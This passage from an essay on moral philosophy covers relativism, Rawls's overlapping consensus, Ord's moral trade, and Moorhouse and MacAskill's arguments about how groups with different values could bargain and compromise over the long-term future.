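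He also argues that relativists need his view. Leah and Omar share a framework, utilitarianism, but disagree about what it requires. To say that both are right, a relativist would have to give each a second framework for interpreting the first, and then perhaps a third for interpreting the second.

Davis's position is consistent, but it is hard to see what would make Leah right and Omar wrong. Enoch can say that one of them has missed a moral fact. Davis cannot appeal to an independent fact, and the rules of moral argument do not settle which of them is right. He answers that this objection requires a viewpoint above that of people who already know everything relevant, and that no such viewpoint exists. But then saying that one of them is right seems to add little to the fact that each insists on being right. The British philosopher Crispin Wright defended a similar position and later abandoned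 it because of the objection that a false belief must involve some failure in how the person formed it.

So anti-realists do not have to become relativists, though they may find Davis's idea of truth too thin to be worth keeping. His coordination argument is more convincing for capital punishment than for the ultimate good. A country needs one law on executions, but a hedonist and a Catholic can both obey it without agreeing about what is good for its own sake.

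## What people can secure without agreeing on the ultimate good

A hedonist and a Catholic can both think a ban on executions is a good law, rather than merely obey it, without agreeing on what is good for its own sake. The hedonist may support the ban because executions cause fear and grief, and the Catholic because he thinks every human life is sacred. Where people can't find rules they all support, they may still be able to bargain.

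### Accepting the same rules for different reasons

John Rawls thought the burdens of judgment would always keep the citizens of a free country from agreeing about the good. He therefore looked for agreement only on the basic rules of political life, such as which rights people have and who may make laws. In what he called an "overlapping consensus", people with different views of the good accept these rules, each for reasons within their own view. For example, a religious believer may support freedom of worship because her faith teaches that belief must be free, while a follower of Kant supports it because he values autonomy.

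Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, or *modus vivendi*. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they sometimes tolerated each other, but each had a reason to stop once it was strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, a group that grew from a tenth of the population to nine-tenths would still keep the rules, because it thinks they are right. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) quotes Rawls's phrase for this difference, that the parties to an overlapping consensus cooperate "for the right reasons".

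But Rawls expected only "reasonable" people to join the consensus, meaning people who are willing to live by fair terms if others will, and who accept that careful people can disagree with them about the good. Someone who thinks the state must save souls by banning heresy is not reasonable in this sense, so his refusal does not count against the consensus. One objection is that the consensus then works only among people who already accept most of its terms.

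Rawls could reply that he was asking whether a free society could last, given how many different views its own freedom produces, and not trying to convert the man who wants to ban heresy. He also thought that a truce could slowly turn into a consensus. People who tolerate their neighbours because they have no choice may come to value toleration, and their grandchildren may read their scriptures differently. This seems to have happened to many Catholics and Protestants, but it took a very long time. Until a consensus forms, the reasonable citizens have only a truce with everyone else.

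An overlapping consensus also leaves some conflicts about the good unsettled. A constitution can protect Ruth's right to love wilderness and Sam's right to love music, but it won't determine what they should do with a valley that Ruth wants to leave alone and Sam wants for a concert hall.

### Moral trade

Ord, a philosopher, describes two friends who disagree about animals. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to charities that help the poor. Paul thinks the good her money does far outweighs his small sacrifice, and Victoria is delighted to have roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering. Both think the agreement makes the world better, though neither has changed their moral views.

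Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. It can work even when the two people want opposite things. In another of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they instead give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

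They could still reach this agreement if each thought their own campaign was twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the combined effect of the two donations as equal to a $500 donation to her campaign. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, which she would prefer if she thinks a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to her campaign. Christopher can make the same calculation about his campaign.

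Sometimes no single option is better for both people, but a gamble is. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have a charitable project, and an afternoon spent working separately is worth 5 to each of them. If they both work on Ruth's project, the afternoon is worth 10 to her and 4 to him, and if they both work on Sam's, the values are reversed. Neither will join the other's project. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 7.

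Trust is harder to establish in moral trades than in ordinary ones. Paul can't watch Victoria donate, and she can't watch him eat. He can ask for her receipts, and each could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the agreement. But Victoria also has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway. She can't check what he would otherwise have done, and he may not know himself. Ord thinks this problem is smallest when an agreement is short and the people are friends.

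Strangers who disagree have also made deals that served both sides. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched Al Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt with Ralph Nader supporters in closely fought states. Each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. Gore then got a vote where it might matter, and Nader got one that counted just as much towards the 5% share he needed for federal funding. The owners of several sites closed them because they feared prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that such exchanges are legal if they are honest and no money changes hands.

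Moral trade can encourage bad behaviour, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that Victoria will pay him to stop. It can also make the world worse by the standards of people outside the trade. A gun campaigner who relied on Rebecca's $1,000 may think her agreement with Christopher was a disaster. Ord doubts that these problems would outweigh the benefits, partly because people would stop offering trades that they thought made things worse.

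### Bargaining over the future

In their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to the far future. They think that if only a narrow range of futures is any good, humanity is most likely to reach one through trade. They suggest this could work even if only a small minority held the correct moral view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

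Bargaining is easiest between groups that want different things. Suppose one group would be content if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia, while total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible everywhere. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both get almost everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a similar division in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, with environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

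Groups can also care about different times or have different attitudes to risk. People who want to help those alive today could take their share early, while more patient people wait for a larger one. A group that doesn't mind risk could trade a smaller but safer claim for a claim to a galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

These bargains work best if neither group minds what the other does with its share. Someone who thinks it is terrible to fill galaxies with blissful creatures who know nothing will still object if it happens far away.

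Groups that want the same resources may be able to create what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "hybrid good". For example, hedonists who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build one society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each control half of all resources, and each regards the other's preferred use of them as worthless. If value is proportional to resources and they act separately, each gets 50% of their ideal. If there is a hybrid use that each thinks is 80% as good as their own favourite, they can devote everything to it and each get 80%. A hybrid helps them both only if each thinks it is more than half as good as their own favourite.

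A hybrid can help both people even if one is much weaker. Suppose Sam controls 90% of the resources and Ruth 10%, and devoting all the resources to the hybrid would give each of them 80% of their ideal. Sam won't agree to that, because he can get 90% alone. But they could devote a quarter of the resources to the hybrid and let Sam use the rest as he likes. Sam then gets 95% of his ideal and Ruth gets 20%, twice what she could achieve alone.

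### Views that gain little from trade

Leah and Omar, the two utilitarians, have much less to offer each other. Leah wants as much calm as possible, and Omar wants as much rapture as possible. Neither cares where or when the feeling occurs, so they can't divide the galaxies by place or time. They would also struggle to find a good hybrid. If some mild contentment were halfway between calm and rapture, each might think it only a tenth as good as their favourite.

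Moorhouse and MacAskill think this problem is general. When two people value resources without limit and each has a very particular idea of the best way to use them, a compromise will probably achieve little more than if each used their own share separately. They add that people whose views seem similar may have the least to trade. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in life, but they worship different gods, and nobody can serve both at once. Annie could probably strike a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with Bob.

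However, similar views do not always cause trouble. If Leah thinks a galaxy of rapture is 95% as good as a galaxy of calm, she gets 97.5% of her ideal when she and Omar each take half the galaxies. They gain little from trade because the even split already gives them most of what they want.

Leah and Omar may also have a reason to make peace even if they have nothing to trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups competing for power may do better to compromise than to fight for everything. If Leah and Omar have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the galaxies, each can expect 45% of their ideal from fighting, compared with 50% from an even split.

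How much people want may also depend on when they bargain. A man who would now be satisfied with a long, comfortable life for his family might settle for a very small share of the universe. Once he has that life, he may start to care about things he can never have enough of. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that people may be more willing to accept a shared process for deciding such questions now, before they know what they would want after reflection, because once they know, those who expect to lose have a reason to refuse.

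If the correct view values resources without limit, its supporters will depend heavily on the share they start with. Encouragingly, the few people who care about what happens on that scale today are unusually altruistic. But great wealth could give many other people unlimited wants too. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer what they call a rough guess that if one person in a thousand were altruistic in the right way, about one in a hundred of the people with unlimited wants would be.

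### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Ruth cares about animals and Sam does not. Sam could threaten to mistreat an enormous number of them unless Ruth gives him some of her resources. If she agrees, she has less to spend on what she values, and if she refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, she would prefer a world without Sam, whereas after a moral trade both people think things have improved.

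Even a few such threats could do great harm if people carried them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources. If bad things matter exactly as much as good ones, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value, because 1% of the resources produce something bad instead of something good. If bad things matter 100 times as much, that 1% outweighs all the good the other 99% could do, and the future is worse than nothing.

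Many legal systems already ban blackmail and extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that none rules out every threat of this kind. For example, someone might threaten to do something legal, such as open a factory farm. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not looked into the subject deeply. Little public research exists on it, partly because people worry that writing about such threats could make them more likely.

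### Who takes part in the bargain

If only a few people have power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, pointed out that a small group chosen at random is also more likely to contain an unusually large share of people with the correct view. Concentrating power is still a bad gamble if trade lets a small minority achieve a great deal.

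Suppose one person in a hundred holds the correct view, and that with even a little power such people could secure 40% of the value of the best possible future through trade. If one person chosen at random ruled alone, and rulers with other views produced nothing of value, the future would on average be 1% as good as it could be. If a thousand people chosen at random shared power, at least one of them would almost certainly hold the correct view, and the average would be close to 40%. Real rulers are not chosen at random, and OscarD thinks people who seek power have worse values than average. Moorhouse replied that having more people in power might also mean having more who would do something terrible with it.

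Majority rule can also prevent trades, because people may vote to ban something that most of them don't care about but a minority values enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. They suggest that these drugs may do society fairly little harm, while some people value them highly. Similarly, the experiences that a hedonist minority values most might be illegal everywhere, even in galaxies that nobody else wants.

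Animals and people who do not exist yet can't protest or bargain, so they have to rely on others. Chickens depend on Victoria, who can protect them only as far as her means of bargaining allow. If moral realism is true, the correct moral view might have no supporters, in which case nobody would bargain for what it recommends. Ord thinks people's moral views probably cluster around the truth, so that improving the world by the standards of those views would tend to improve it by the correct standard too. Someone who shares Sinhababu's low opinion of ordinary moral beliefs would find this less reassuring.

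### Concern for others and a balance of power

Ruth might get what she wants without bargaining if Sam has some of the "niceness" that Carlsmith thinks could soften value fragility. Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that they expect to still care, after reflection, about other people getting what they want, particularly people who are similar to them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this hope to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. They are doubtful because reflection may change people almost beyond recognition.

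Carlsmith also asked whether a balance of power would help people who have no power themselves. Many people feel safer with a future shaped by several groups than by one, even if none of the groups shares their values. He found few good arguments for this feeling. If ten groups divided the galaxies and each pursued its own ideal as hard as it could, Ruth might find all ten shares worthless. She would do better if the groups thought it important in itself to let others run their own affairs, because they might then leave her a share.

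Sharing power can also make people less likely to fight. Suppose Ruth expects to get only 1% of her ideal if Sam stays in charge, while a rebellion would give her a 10% chance of getting everything and otherwise leave her with nothing. Rebelling gives her 10% on average, so she has a reason to try it. If reliable institutions guaranteed her 30%, she would no longer have that reason. Carlsmith suggested this mainly for conflict between humans and AI systems, but he noted that people already do something similar with one another. Such an arrangement is closer to Rawls's truce than to an overlapping consensus, because it lasts only as long as Ruth expects less from rebellion than from peace.

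### How good the result might be

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the chance of reaching a mostly great future through trade depends on which moral view is correct. The table gives their verdicts, assuming people carry out enough threats to use up a small but meaningful share of future resources.

| If the correct moral view holds that | A mostly great future through trade is |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, bads cancel goods before the limit applies, and bads do not matter much more than goods | likely |
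| Value has an upper limit, bads cancel goods before the limit applies, and bads matter much more than goods | unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or worse |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads do not matter much more than goods | uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines unusually well with others |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads matter much more than goods | unlikely |

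If nobody carried out such threats, they think trade would fail to produce a mostly great future only according to views that value resources without limit. They therefore recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this could nearly fulfil many of them while taking very little from the others. Leah and Omar could both accept this advice, since each would lose only a few galaxies.

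In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely. Forethought's *Better Futures* also puts the figure below 10%.

These estimates are MacAskill's personal judgments, and he did not calculate them from a model. He calls the latest one "my own best guess", and it leaves out the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as "a big caveat". An estimate of 8% could mean that nearly every likely future is about 8% as good as the best one, or that there is an 8% chance of the best future and a 92% chance of one with almost no value.

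### Criticisms of aiming for the best future

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online forum thread from April 2026, readers questioned Moorhouse about the essays. One reader, James, expected future people to have changed so much that, by our standards, the future will be neither good nor bad on average. Moorhouse replied that someone could still reasonably hope for a great future if what she wants is easy for others to provide. She might need only her own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. He added that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still have far more joy, freedom and discovery than the world has ever had.

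Another reader, Rafael, thought Moorhouse and MacAskill put too much emphasis on the best futures, which by their own account neither agreement nor trade is likely to produce. He would rather improve institutions, technology and people's moral psychology, so that society moves reliably towards something better, even if it never reaches the best. He also mentioned the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. A walker in fog who always goes uphill may end up on a small hill and might have to go down again to reach the mountain, but she may be wise to stay on the hill if she doesn't know where the mountain is.

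In reply, Moorhouse agreed that it could be a mistake to do whatever gives the best chance of a great future, for example by putting all power in one person's hands and hoping for the best. He treats aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb, and hopes it will usually lead to much the same actions as aiming for modest improvements. Both approaches give reasons to stop anyone from gaining too much power.
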